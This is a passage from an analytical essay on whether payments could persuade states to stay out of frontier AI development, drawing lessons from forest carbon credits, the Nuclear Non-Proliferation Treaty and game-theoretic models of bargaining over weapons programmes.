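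Lowering the price makes the mix of sellers worse. If the buyer halved the uniform payment to 0.25, all 84 safe plots would stay in the scheme, but only about 5 plots would be saved, and the share of payments wasted would rise from 90% to 94%. The cost of each plot saved would still fall, from 5.1 to about 4.2, so a buyer short of money might prefer the lower price. Some advocates of discounts have defended them as a way to screen out worthless credits, but in this model discounts increase the share of credits that are worthless.

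A stricter baseline screens out worthless credits, up to a point. An average owner of 100 plots would keep 84 without the scheme and 93 within it, giving up about 2.1 in profits from clearing. With an accurate baseline of 84, the buyer pays for about nine plots. With a baseline of 87, it pays 3.2 for about six plots, and the owner still joins, so the buyer gets nine saved plots at about 0.34 each. At a baseline of 90, the payment drops to about 1.7, which is less than the owner gives up, so the owner leaves and clears the nine plots the scheme would have saved.

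*Policy design for effective and equitable reductions in deforestation emissions* (Latka, Baylis and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of this problem worldwide. It builds on van Benthem and Kerr's model, uses satellite records of tree loss from 2001 to 2020 to estimate how land users respond to farm revenues, and then simulates a carbon price of $80 per tonne. If a buyer could pay only to prevent clearing that would otherwise have happened, emissions from deforestation between 2021 and 2030 would fall by 32%. But 93% of the carbon in the world's forests is unlikely to be released in that period even without payments. Paying every holder of forest would cost $55 trillion, and only about 3% of that would go to additional emissions savings.

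Even if the buyer could set the right payment for each county, 70% of the money spent at $80 per tonne would change nothing. At $10 per tonne, roughly the market price of forest credits in 2022, the figure was 95%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they come from simulations in which land users expect current revenues to last forever. Price works in the same direction in the worked example, where the low offer attracts only states that would have stayed out anyway.

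### What the payments achieved

In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), Swinfield, Williams and colleagues combined six independent evaluations of 44 early REDD+ projects, 45% of those producing credits by 2020. The evaluators compared forest loss in each project with loss in similar forest elsewhere, matched on traits such as accessibility and history of clearing. In total, the projects claimed to have avoided 10.7 times as much deforestation as the evaluations justified (95% interval 5.4 to 26.5).

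Most of the excess came from a few very large issuers. The average ratio per project was 4.1, and the combined ratio without the nine largest issuers was about 4.0. Even so, clearing was lower than in the matched forest in 36 of the 44 projects, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12, and three projects achieved more than they claimed. iDiv, a German centre for biodiversity research, found similarly mixed results in 66 project units, many of them probably the same projects. Clearing was significantly lower than expected in 21 units and higher in 11.

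Adverse selection explains only part of the ratio of 10.7, which also reflects exaggeration by sellers. Developers chose their own reference areas for estimating the baseline, and these tended to be easier to reach and more exposed to clearing than the projects. One Peruvian project had a mean travel time of 25.5 hours, against 13.8 hours for the reference area next to it. That fits the model, because remote forest is cheap to enrol and unlikely to be cleared. But developers could also choose among approved forecasting methods, and both they and the certifiers earned more from a higher forecast. When researchers applied the different methods to four projects, the highest baseline was on average more than 14 times the lowest. Swinfield and colleagues tentatively attribute more of the excess to forecasting than to the choice of reference areas.

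Defenders of the credits objected that the evaluators' global satellite data missed clearing that the projects' own maps picked up. Swinfield and colleagues checked this within the project areas and found the reverse, with a median loss of 0.26% a year in the global data against 0.17% in the projects' figures. A harder objection to answer is that projects might be located where local threats are unusually high, for reasons no dataset captures. The matched forest used for comparison would then be under less threat than the project forest, and evaluators would underestimate how much clearing the projects prevented. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* tests how strong such hidden threats would have to be to explain the excess credits, and concludes that they are unlikely to account for all of them.

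A randomised trial avoids the dispute over baselines, because the places that receive no offer show what would have happened without one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, summarises a trial of payments for not clearing forest. Only 32% of eligible owners enrolled, but they cut their forest loss by 88%, and total loss fell by 54%. These results are surprising if the payments mainly attracted people who would not have cleared anyway. Had the enrollees been average, their 88% cut would have lowered total loss by about 28%. For total loss to fall by 54% without any change among the other owners, the enrollees must have been responsible for about 61% of the expected clearing. The comparison assumes that 32% of owners held 32% of the forest, which may be wrong. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that every voluntary scheme mainly attracts people who would have done what it pays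 for anyway.

Rethink Priorities estimated from this and other evidence that 60% to 100% of the emission reductions reported under REDD+ were real. The evaluations of the 44 projects imply closer to 9%, at least for early project credits. A payment that works in a trial can evidently lose most of its effect in a market where sellers choose which forests to enrol and how to forecast deforestation. Rethink Priorities also notes that in non-randomised studies much of the benefit reversed once payments stopped.

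### Paying whole countries and provinces

Buyers have responded by moving from projects to whole jurisdictions (countries, states or provinces). This follows van Benthem and Kerr's advice to enlarge the unit, and it stops developers from picking their own reference areas. The main standards now use a jurisdiction's average deforestation over five or six years as its baseline, calculated by independent analysts. But a new highway, a change of government or a drought affects a whole province at once, so the errors don't cancel out. According to Swinfield and colleagues, clearing in jurisdictions outside any scheme has differed from such baselines by as much as 100%.

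A jurisdiction that expects deforestation to fall anyway can therefore enrol at the right moment and sell credits for doing nothing. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* tested for this with satellite data from every jurisdiction eligible for the voluntary market. Two simple indicators predicted over 30% of the errors in the baselines, enough that governments could generate millions of worthless credits by timing their entry. The same rules discourage enrolment where deforestation is rising, though payments might achieve the most there.

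The researchers found no systematic evidence that governments had exploited this so far. But in about half of the enrolled jurisdictions, clearing jumped temporarily just before crediting began. They suspect that private landowners expected restrictions and cleared land while they still could. If so, the offer caused some of the clearing it was supposed to prevent.

Results from individual programmes are only starting to arrive. *Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?* (2026) evaluates the programme in East Kalimantan, an Indonesian province that was among the first to receive payments for results. It compares the province with a weighted mix of other places and finds no statistically significant effect between 2019 and 2024. With only one province to study, the evaluation could easily have missed a modest effect. Indonesia was also reforming its national forest policy in those years,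 which makes it harder to tell what the provincial programme added.

### Countries that had already kept their forests

Countries with a lot of forest and little clearing disagree with the assumption so far that paying someone who would have behaved well anyway is a waste. They have left their trees standing for decades while others cleared theirs and grew richer, and a scheme that pays only for reduced damage offers them nothing. *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines*, which examines French Guiana and the Brazilian state of Amapá, finds that baselines based on past deforestation give strong incentives only to the major deforesters. Countries with low rates can earn more only by showing that their deforestation will soon rise, which tempts them to inflate their forecasts.

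The complaint is partly about justice and partly practical. If a government learns that good conduct earns nothing and a credible threat earns millions, it has a reason to create one. Banerjee, Franks and colleagues (2026), in *Jurisdictional Reward Funds for Tropical Forest Conservation and Restoration*, describe a similar problem after a country enrols, a "ratchet effect" in schemes that adjust each country's baseline to its past performance. A country that does well this year faces a tougher target later, so it holds back. They would instead judge every country against a common reference level, which removes the ratchet but moves back towards paying for forest that was never in danger.

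Past restraint is also an imperfect guide to the future. *High-integrity forest carbon credits* makes this point about Indigenous and other communities in Colombia that hold their land collectively. Their forests have been cleared far less than unprotected land, which can make a payment to them look non-additional. A payment that would have changed nothing ten years ago might now save a good deal of forest, because miners, loggers and farmers are moving closer and the communities often lack the money to keep them out.

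Some buyers have accepted the fairness argument, or at least bought anyway. By June 2024, Guyana, which still has most of its forest, had received $150 million for protecting and restoring it, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Average Prices for Jurisdictional REDD+ Credits to Reach $15 in 2028* (2024).

In AI, the fairness claim is strongest for capable states that hold back by choice. Imagine two states that would each have 5% odds if they entered, one of which stays out because its government fears a catastrophe. A buyer that pays only for additional restraint gives the reckless state $20 billion and the careful one nothing. The careful state's next government may well announce a programme. Minor states could also be tempted to feign ambition. If a minor state could do so convincingly for $1 billion, it would profit on average as long as it had more than a 5% chance of receiving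 an entrant's $20 billion.

The ratchet effect would also apply. If an entrant honestly dismantled its programme, its odds might be below 3% when the agreement came up for renewal, and its price might have fallen from $20 billion to a few million dollars. It would do better to keep its engineers together and its chips working, which is the opposite of what the buyers want.

A state that never had a programme or any prospect of one has a much weaker claim. Guyana's forest stores carbon whatever the government's motives, and the country gives up timber and farmland by leaving it alone. A minor state that promises not to train frontier models gives up no comparable income. It may have a good case for a share of AI's benefits because it is poor or bears risks that others create, but that case doesn't depend on its promise.

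### When low-pressure sites are worth protecting

Many conservation programmes end up in remote places where few people want to clear land. Delacote, Le Velly and Simonet (2024) argue in *Distinguishing potential and effective additionality of forest conservation interventions* that this isn't always a mistake. In their model, a community that would gain *b* from each unit of land cleared, with costs that rise as it clears more, clears an amount equal to *b* if left alone. They call this amount potential additionality, because it is the most a project could save. Effective additionality is the amount a project actually saves, which depends on whether anyone can enforce the rules. Enforcement tends to fail where institutions are weak and the profits from clearing are high. A project may therefore save a larger share of the land at risk where clearing is less profitable, even though less land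 is at risk there.

Their earlier study of six projects in the Brazilian Amazon gives this some support. Organisations concerned only with conservation tended to choose places under less pressure and still reduced clearing. The study found no evidence that projects combining conservation with development reduced it. The conservation-only group seems to consist of a single project, so this is weak evidence at most.

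Among plausible entrants, a state with lower odds of entering can be the better one to pay if it is more likely to keep its promise. Suppose one state has a 10% chance of entering and asks for $70 billion, but its promise has only a 30% chance of holding because its armed forces want the technology. Another has a 4% chance of entering, asks for $10 billion, and has a 90% chance of keeping its word. Paying the first state averts an expected 0.03 entrants, at about $2.3 trillion per entrant averted. Paying the second averts an expected 0.036, at about $280 billion each. Payments to minor states still avert nothing, however reliable their promises, because those states would not have entered anyway.

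### Why an AI baseline is harder to estimate

As with payments to protect forests, the sellers who give up least should be the first to accept payments for AI restraint. But the methods for finding out whether a payment worked mostly don't carry over from forests to AI. People clear forest every year in thousands of places, and satellites record it in squares about 30 metres across, so evaluators can learn how quickly a given kind of forest disappears and find similar forest that nobody is paying to protect. Hardly any state has reached the AI frontier. At most ten could plausibly enter, they differ in almost every respect, and each one's decision depends on what the others do, so there is no comparison group.

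Suppose the buyers pay all eight entrants $160 billion and none of them tries to reach the frontier. The buyers would see this if the payments had worked, but also if a serious attempt cost $500 billion and none of the eight had ever intended one. Counting how many reach the frontier wouldn't settle the matter either, because even if all eight tried, each with a 5% chance of success, there would be a 66% chance that none succeeded. Swinfield and colleagues want forest buyers to issue credits only after checking the results against matched forest, but buyers of AI restraint would have to decide in advance which states to believe and might never learn whether they were right.

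Buyers can observe a state's computing hardware. That is enough to rule out most minor states, so states are easier to sort than forest owners. Among the remaining states, hardware shows what a government could attempt but not whether it would. Paying states according to their hardware would also encourage them to buy more of it. Unlike an inflated forecast of deforestation, a cluster built to impress buyers can train models, so the pretence would improve the state's actual chances of developing advanced AI.

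Latka and colleagues point to a tax on clearing as a way to avoid baselines. Owners who would never have cleared pay no tax, so the government doesn't need to identify them. The AI equivalent is a penalty on building. In the worked example, an entrant would stay out if it expected the penalty to cost it more than $20 billion, and the minor states would neither pay nor receive anything. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies partly on such penalties. Latka and colleagues worry that a forest tax would fall hardest on poor countries, where most of the clearing happens, and they suggest compensating lower-income countries that adopt one. That works for forests because income is easy to observe and the countries with the most to give up are often poor. The plausible entrants in AI are mostly rich, so compensation based on income would again go to the minor states.

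## What the nuclear treaty's long membership list shows

The nuclear treaty is the closest governments have come to testing a uniform offer. For more than fifty years it has offered much the same terms to every state without a bomb, and about 190 states have joined. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, though dozens could build them, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the first of two essays from the Washington think tank CSIS. If the treaty caused most of that restraint, a broad offer can work even when most of the states that accept it give up little. If it mainly enrolled countries that were never going to build a bomb, it has the same weakness as paying forest owners who had no plans to clear their land.

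The list of states outside the treaty seems to favour the second reading, but it doesn't settle the question. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the NPT is the most widely subscribed international accord in existence, with four outliers: India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. All four have nuclear weapons. (South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, hasn't joined either, and has none.) As adverse selection would predict, the states that most wanted the bomb refused to join or withdrew. But the same states would still be outside the treaty if it had stopped twenty other countries from building one.

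### Three kinds of member

The second essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, divides signatories into three types. The first type never wanted nuclear weapons. Joining changes none of its plans, gives it access to peaceful nuclear technology and spares it the criticism that holdouts attract. The second type intended to pursue nuclear weapons but signs reluctantly because its allies press it to, it wants the technology and it fears becoming a pariah. The treaty then restrains it, because inspectors watch its facilities and other governments may respond to a violation with sanctions or force.

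The third type of state signs under one set of leaders, and later leaders want a bomb and regret that it signed. They could withdraw, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans to the powers most likely to stop them. Iran may be an example. It ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah, and the government that took power in 1979 inherited the commitment. A government might also sign already intending to cheat, and nobody could tell it apart from the others at the time.

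Asking governments whether they want nuclear weapons wouldn't help, because a state that does has good reason to pretend otherwise. The NPT entitles ambitious members to nothing extra, so showing ambition mostly brings suspicion. Payments for AI restraint, however, would tempt states to exaggerate their ambition.

This can badly distort a simple comparison of members and outsiders, as an invented example shows. Suppose 24 of 100 states want a bomb, and half of those 24 will start a programme if nothing stops them. When a treaty opens for signature, all 76 uninterested states join, along with 16 of the states that want a bomb. The other eight stay out.

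| | Programmes among 92 members | Programmes among 8 outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | – | 12 |
| The treaty restrains nobody | 8 (9%) | 4 (50%) | 12 |
| The treaty halves the chance of a programme among members that want a bomb | 4 (4%) | 4 (50%) | 8 |

Even when the treaty restrains nobody, members are less than a fifth as likely as outsiders to start a programme. To find the treaty's real effect, a researcher would have to compare the total with the 12 programmes that would have begun without a treaty, and nobody can observe that number. The CSIS essay therefore questions whether statistics can ever settle the matter. It borrows a term from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who call a question "fundamentally unidentified" when no feasible data could separate a cause's effect from the effects of the factors that accompany it. A clean answer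 would require rerunning history without the NPT or choosing its members by lottery. The essay leaves open that someone might find a good substitute, such as an event that pushed some governments into the treaty for reasons unrelated to their interest in a bomb, but doesn't propose one.

### Compliance that costs little

The suspicion applies to treaties in general. In the early 1990s several scholars observed that states mostly keep their international agreements with very little enforcement. They concluded that the remaining violations were management problems, better handled with help and clarification than with punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but rejected that conclusion. They argued that governments choose the terms of their own treaties and often choose ones that require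 little more than they would have done anyway. When they do, high compliance shows mainly that the treaty required little.

Downs and colleagues focus on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. States usually have more to gain by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement. Good behaviour under shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how well a deep one would work. An AI agreement with 150 minor signatories and a perfect record would be a very shallow treaty.

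The NPT is harder to classify because its depth depends on the member. A country with no reactors gives up almost nothing, while a country with capable engineers and a hostile neighbour may be giving up more than under any other commitment it has made. The overall compliance rate combines both kinds of member. In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow counts nine states that sought nuclear weapons while they were members, so about 95% of the non-nuclear members never did. That figure is less impressive than it looks because most of those members never considered seeking the weapons.

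The history of inspections suggests that the treaty was not what kept many members from building a bomb. It gives each non-nuclear member 18 months to bring an inspection agreement into force, but Kaplow reports an average delay of nearly ten years. As late as 1995, only 55% of members had a comprehensive agreement. States with little nuclear infrastructure can also sign a Small Quantities Protocol, which removes most of the duty to declare material and most of the inspectors' access. So for the treaty's first 25 years, a large part of the membership went without full inspections, and hardly any of those states tried to build a bomb. The notable exception is North Korea, which joined in 1985 but had no inspection agreement in force until 1992. Fear of sanctions can restrain a country even without inspectors, so the treaty may still have restrained some of the others. But its defenders rely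 most on inspections, which barely operated in these states.

Members have often complained about the treaty but rarely left it, which is weak evidence that many gave up little by joining. Non-nuclear states have protested for decades that the five recognised nuclear powers have not disarmed as they promised, and several of the treaty's review conferences, including those of 2005 and 2015, ended without an agreed text. Only North Korea has left. A state that gave up nothing has little reason to leave over a broken promise, but Germany and Japan also stayed, even though they were capable of building nuclear weapons and so had given up more.

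The best-known reply to this kind of scepticism came out of a dispute about the International Monetary Fund. Members that accept Article VIII of its charter promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade, and Simmons (2000) found that governments that made this promise mostly kept it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether the promise compelled them or whether the conditions that led them to sign would have produced the same behaviour anyway. She argued that a fair test must account even for reasons that researchers can't observe directly. After correcting for these, she found that the commitment itself had little effect.

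Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed von Stein's statistics, which depend on strong assumptions about how the unobserved reasons are distributed. They also made the simpler point that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence that willing states join first doesn't show that joining changes no state's behaviour. This also limits what anyone can infer from Downs and colleagues' argument. In the invented example, the treaty that halves the chance of a programme has 76 members that never needed restraining, yet it still prevents four programmes. It lowers the chance of a programme by about 4 percentage points for the average member, and by 25 points for members that want a bomb.

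The effect of membership on the average signatory is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the few with the means and motive to build nuclear weapons. Anyone offering incentives for AI restraint mostly needs to know about those few.

### What the statistics can settle

Of 13 quantitative studies in a tally that CSIS reproduces, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies disagree partly because governments hide weapons programmes, so researchers differ over which ones existed and when they started and stopped. There are so few cases that reclassifying a handful can overturn a result. The secrecy could bias the findings in either direction. Membership would look more effective than it is if members take more care to hide their programmes, and less effective if inspectors expose programmes that would have gone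 unnoticed outside the treaty.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) analysed the decision to start a weapons programme separately from the possession of a finished weapon. They accounted for each country's ability to build a bomb, scored on a seven-point index. They found that treaty members were less likely to start programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation across the international system.

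That combination matches the invented example, in which a treaty that restrains nobody has members with few programmes and leaves the total unchanged. But it would be a mistake to rely heavily on the system-level result, because there is only one international system and much besides the treaty changed in it after 1970. For instance, nuclear know-how spread, which should have raised the number of programmes and could have hidden a real effect of the treaty.

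Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, dealt with selection more directly. Using data from 1970 to 2000, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify, given its characteristics and its earlier willingness to make such commitments. They then matched each member in a given year with a very similar country outside the treaty and compared the two groups. According to CSIS, the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a reduction of 83%.

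Matching can only account for what researchers can measure, and the data don't include a government's private wish for a bomb. By a rough calculation, if the treaty restrained nobody, members that resembled their matched outsiders on paper but had no interest in a bomb would have to make up 83% of the matched members to explain the whole gap. That would be a large error for a method designed to avoid it, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also indicate that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. A smaller error is more plausible. If half of the matched members had no interest in a bomb, the treaty's effect on the other half would still be a substantial reduction of about 66%.

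The gap of 5.5 percentage points is an estimate for members that had a close match outside the treaty. It doesn't show that the treaty prevents about ten programmes at any given time across all 185 or so non-nuclear members, many of which may have had no programme to prevent. But because it is limited to matched members, it comes nearer than Jo and Gartzke's study to the question about the few. Nobody could repeat the exercise with current data, since almost the only states still outside the treaty are four that have nuclear weapons.

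The CSIS essay calls this study the most credible statistical answer so far but does not treat the relationship as causal. That caution seems about right. The study makes it hard to believe that the treaty did nothing, but the estimated size of the effect depends on how well the matching captured what governments wanted.

### What a signature tells other governments

Even if a treaty only sorts states by what they already wanted, the sorting might be useful to observers. Building on this idea, Kaplow argues that several treaties of increasing strictness reveal more than a single treaty, because a lukewarm state signs only the weakest while a committed one signs them all.

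Kaplow applied this to 22 agreements on nonproliferation and nuclear security, using the kind of statistical model that political scientists use to place legislators on a scale by their votes. The model gives each state a score for each year and allows some agreements to reveal more than others. The NPT, the best-known agreement, ranked in the middle by how much joining it revealed about what a government wanted, perhaps because the pressure to join was so strong.

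He then looked at how other governments responded when a state pursued or already had nuclear weapons. The data cover pairs of states from 1957 to 2001, with more than 30,000 yearly observations. One state threatened or imposed sanctions on the other in about 0.6% of observations, and considered or carried out a military attack in about 0.1%. Among the pairs at higher risk, targets with a high score (one standard deviation above the average) were about 9 percentage points less likely to face sanctions than targets with a low score (one standard deviation below), and about 10 points less likely to have another state consider attacking them.

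However, with the rest of a state's record held constant, the odds of sanctions were roughly four to eight times as high for NPT members as for non-members. Kaplow suggests that the treaty may work partly by mobilising other governments against violators. Those governments seem more patient with violators that have joined many agreements, but readier to punish those that break the treaty's central promise. *Enforcement*, a chapter of Kaplow's book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), keeps the main conclusion that violators more deeply embedded in the regime face milder enforcement.

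The military result is somewhat uncertain, because it disappears when Kaplow counts only the attacks that took place, and there were very few of those. The study also can't show how many states the treaty kept from starting a programme, because every target in the data already had a programme or a weapon.

For AI, the bigger difficulty is that the signal depends on joining being burdensome. Kaplow treats membership as informative partly because an indifferent state would avoid the nuisance of reporting, inspections and ratification. If a buyer pays $20 million for a signature that costs $10 million to honour, an indifferent state signs too, and the signature is evidence only that the government wanted the money.

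Uninterested members might still influence the others. *Compliance*, another chapter of the same book, argues that states look to the regime's record when they decide whether to keep their own promises, so they are more likely to comply after years with few violations than after evidence of widespread cheating. Kaplow finds this reasoning in Japan's deliberations over a bomb, and statistical tests on members' weapons programmes support it. If he is right, comparing members with outsiders misses part of the treaty's effect, because one state's compliance changes what other states do. It is less clear how much a minor state adds to this record, since a government worried about its neighbours learns little from the compliance of a distant country that could not have built a bomb.

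### The few with the means and the motive

The NPT has not stopped determined governments from seeking nuclear weapons. By Kaplow's count, 18 states besides the five recognised nuclear powers have actively sought them since 1940, and half did so at some point while they were members of the treaty.

The treaty may have done better at stopping members from finishing a weapon. According to CSIS, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested its first device in 2006. But Iraq came close. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors treat 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Experts later judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The war, which was fought over Kuwait, ended a programme that inspectors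 had not uncovered.

The inspection agency tightened its rules afterwards and began looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones. It still largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Its reports from early 2003 described Iran's programme in detail, which other governments had known little about. The CSIS essay concludes from such cases that the treaty probably did restrain proliferation, mainly by making programmes harder to hide and easier to stop. This conclusion is consistent with the second essay's doubts about the statistics, but it rests on a judgement about a few cases.

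Those histories also leave out the treaty's possible successes. A government that considered building a bomb but dropped the idea because it expected inspectors to catch it may have left no trace. Research on sanctions has the same problem. In a discussion of Nicholas Miller's work on American nonproliferation policy, a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, notes that leaders anticipate sanctions when they decide whether to pursue the bomb. Because the states most afraid of sanctions never start, the states that end up under sanctions are those that expected to withstand them, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

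Even a perfect estimate of what membership achieved would not isolate the effect of the inducement. In CSIS's account, a reluctant signatory joins for access to technology, but also because allies press it and it fears isolation, and the threat of punishment then helps keep it compliant. CSIS also describes a model by Coe and Vaynman in which the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to restrain their own allies, with the treaty as part of the arrangement. Collusion can't be the whole explanation, because France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War ended.

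The technology may even have worked against the inspections and threats that came with it. Some of the studies that CSIS cites list the sharing of sensitive nuclear technology among the factors that help weapons spread, much as unsupervised chips could help a state move towards frontier AI. None of the studies separates the technology's effect from that of the inspections and threats. Fuhrmann and Lupu's 83%, if it is real, is the effect of the whole package, so it can't be applied to an AI agreement that relies mainly on payment.

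## Why plausible entrants can ask for more than their odds imply

The $20 billion that a plausible entrant asks for in the worked example is the least it would accept, and the buyers might pay much more. If they put the cost of a global catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, removing one entrant's 0.39 percentage points of risk is worth $390 billion to them. Any payment between those amounts leaves both sides better off, and the entrant's odds don't determine where in that range they will settle. If they split the difference, the entrant gets $205 billion, about ten times its minimum, and paying all eight entrants costs $1.64 trillion.

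A minor state has no such range to bargain over. It would accept $10 million, but its restraint would avert nothing, so the buyers have no reason to offer more. Bargaining therefore widens the price gap between the states whose restraint matters and the rest. The size of the gap depends on what each side can threaten and how long it can wait. Most of the theory on this comes from research on nuclear programmes and climate agreements.

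### Concessions for a bomb nobody builds

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models two states that bargain repeatedly with no fixed end. One could build nuclear weapons at a cost, and its rival would lose influence if it did. In each round, the rival offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. The potential builder can accept or start building, and the rival can attack to prevent that. If the cost or fear of attack deters the potential builder, it gets nothing, as in the account from Game Theory 101. When neither deters it, the rival makes concessions immediately and the potential builder accepts.

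An invented example shows the size of the concessions. Suppose the two states dispute benefits worth 100 a year. The potential builder now gets 30 and would get 50 if it had the bomb, which costs 100 to build. At an interest rate of 5%, that cost is equivalent to 5 a year, so the state will forgo the bomb for 45 a year, 50% more than it gets now. Its rival keeps 55, compared with 50 if the bomb were built.

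In Spaniel's model, a state that is paid not to build weapons refrains from building them because each year's payment is worth slightly more to it than starting to build. Its rival keeps paying because the state would build if the payments stopped. A deal is possible because not building saves the cost of the weapons.

A state that can build more cheaply gets more, up to a point. If the bomb cost 20, the payment in the example would rise to 49, and if it cost 400 or more, there would be no payment beyond the original 30. But Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a political scientist's blog post on the model, points out that a very low building cost can backfire by giving the potential builder so much bargaining power that its rival would rather attack than pay. The state does best when building is affordable but unattractive. Spaniel accordingly finds in *Bargaining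 Over the Bomb* (2016) that a state sometimes gains when building a bomb becomes more expensive.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to a preventive attack is cutting off the supply of chips, which is cheaper than bombing and much easier to threaten. An entrant whose programme runs on American chips may therefore have little leverage, however good its engineers are, because Washington can stop the programme without paying. In the model, states have more leverage if they have their own hardware, a large stock of it, or a second supplier. Close allies also have more, because cutting them off would hurt Washington politically.

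The model's weakest assumption, as the blog post notes, is that states don't build in secret. Spaniel's later work adds that a deal can fail because of uncertainty about what the potential builder can do, or because the builder expects to lose its ability to build, at which point its rival will stop paying. An AI entrant could easily be in the second situation. If the frontier is advancing so fast that the entrant won't be able to compete in three years, it can't expect payments after that, so it has reason to start building now.

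### Why a state might refuse an early offer

Bas and Coe study when a deal can happen during a weapons programme. In their earlier model, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), one state invests in a programme that advances partly by luck, while another monitors it with imperfect information. Without a deal, the second state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Sometimes it waits too long, and the first state unexpectedly gets the bomb.

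*Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) examines the deals themselves. The two states reach a deal only if a damaging conflict would otherwise follow. They are most likely to do so early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal is better enforced, because the watching state would attack at once if the other cheated, whereas an early deal relies only on sanctions. But a late deal must also be more generous, so a state that expects one turns down the early offer and keeps building.

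To see this in the AI example, suppose an entrant's $30 billion programme has two halves costing $15 billion each. One programme in four gets through the first half, and one in five of those then reaches the frontier, so the overall odds are still 5%. A state that has completed the first half has a 20% chance of gaining $1 trillion for another $15 billion, so it won't stop for less than $185 billion. Now suppose everyone expects the buyers to offer $300 billion at that stage. At the outset, spending $15 billion gives the state a one-in-four chance of $300 billion, for an expected profit of $60 billion, so it would refuse an early offer of $20 billion, or even $50 billion.

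A buyer could avoid this by announcing that it will never pay for a half-finished programme. But once a programme is half finished, paying will look better than letting it continue, and the entrant knows that. Even if the buyers paid only the bare $185 billion at that stage, the entrant would expect about $31 billion from starting. (That is more than the original $20 billion because a programme that fails halfway never spends the second $15 billion.)

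Bas and Coe tested their predictions against the record of nuclear deals and found support, although that record contains few programmes. The theory is harder to apply to AI because it depends on a threat of conflict. The United States might conceivably sabotage a rival's data centre, but hardly anyone would believe such a threat against Canada or Britain. If a deal is only likely when the alternative is a costly conflict, the theory gives little reason to expect one with a friendly entrant. Progress is also harder to judge in AI because a better training method, unlike a large cluster, isn't easy to see, so buyers might not know whether their offer was early or late.

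### When the leader needs a deal

In Stafford and Trager's model, what the laggard can get in return for restraint depends on how much the leader fears it. Research by either state may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both. Any discovery at the leading edge may be transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting gain for the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Until then, a state gets the full benefit of knowledge only it has and half the benefit of knowledge both have, so the leader loses some of that benefit whenever it shares.

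Under a deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing permanently.

Stafford and Trager use the term "Goldilocks effect" for cases where the two sides agree only if the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind, as in their example with a gap of two discoveries. Such a deal also needs high stakes. In the example, a state's loss per period from losing the race is four times its research cost. When Stafford and Trager make the two equal, the sides reach no deal at any gap. The laggard would still accept, but the leader no longer minds a race enough to share anything.

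This pattern doesn't match the asking-price formula, because a state that is far behind may be unable to sell its restraint even at a low price. An entrant that wants to be paid may gain more by closing the gap before talks start than by any argument it could make during them.

Sharing technology works and cash doesn't when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. AI discoveries do come quickly today, but people disagree a great deal about how far off transformative AI is. In some other cases, only cash works.

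An agreement can work without perfect monitoring. In some versions of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard could do research in secret but prefers not to, for instance when accidents would do serious harm. They also consider a leader that can hide its discoveries and shares on a fixed schedule. This can work, but after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell whether it is cheating.

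Stafford and Trager's real-world case is the negotiation of the NPT. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology to states that lacked it. The promise to share peaceful technology came only after other governments objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade. One scholar, Swango, doubts that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint, but he too records that states without the bomb demanded something in return. In Stafford and Trager's reading, the states closest to building a bomb had the leverage. But the treaty made the same promise to every member, including those that could never have built one.

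The model's main limitation for an AI agreement is that the leader keeps developing transformative AI while sharing its old discoveries, so the deal removes a competitor but doesn't halt development. The laggard also never falls further behind, which is how it keeps its threat. A coalition that wanted everyone to stop would have to change this bargain considerably. Because the model has only two players, it probably describes the United States and China better than it describes either of them with Canada.

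### Paying members and paid outsiders

The other three models have one buyer and one seller. In *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, Hoel and Schneider (1997) ask what happens to the group of buyers when countries can choose whether to be buyers or sellers.

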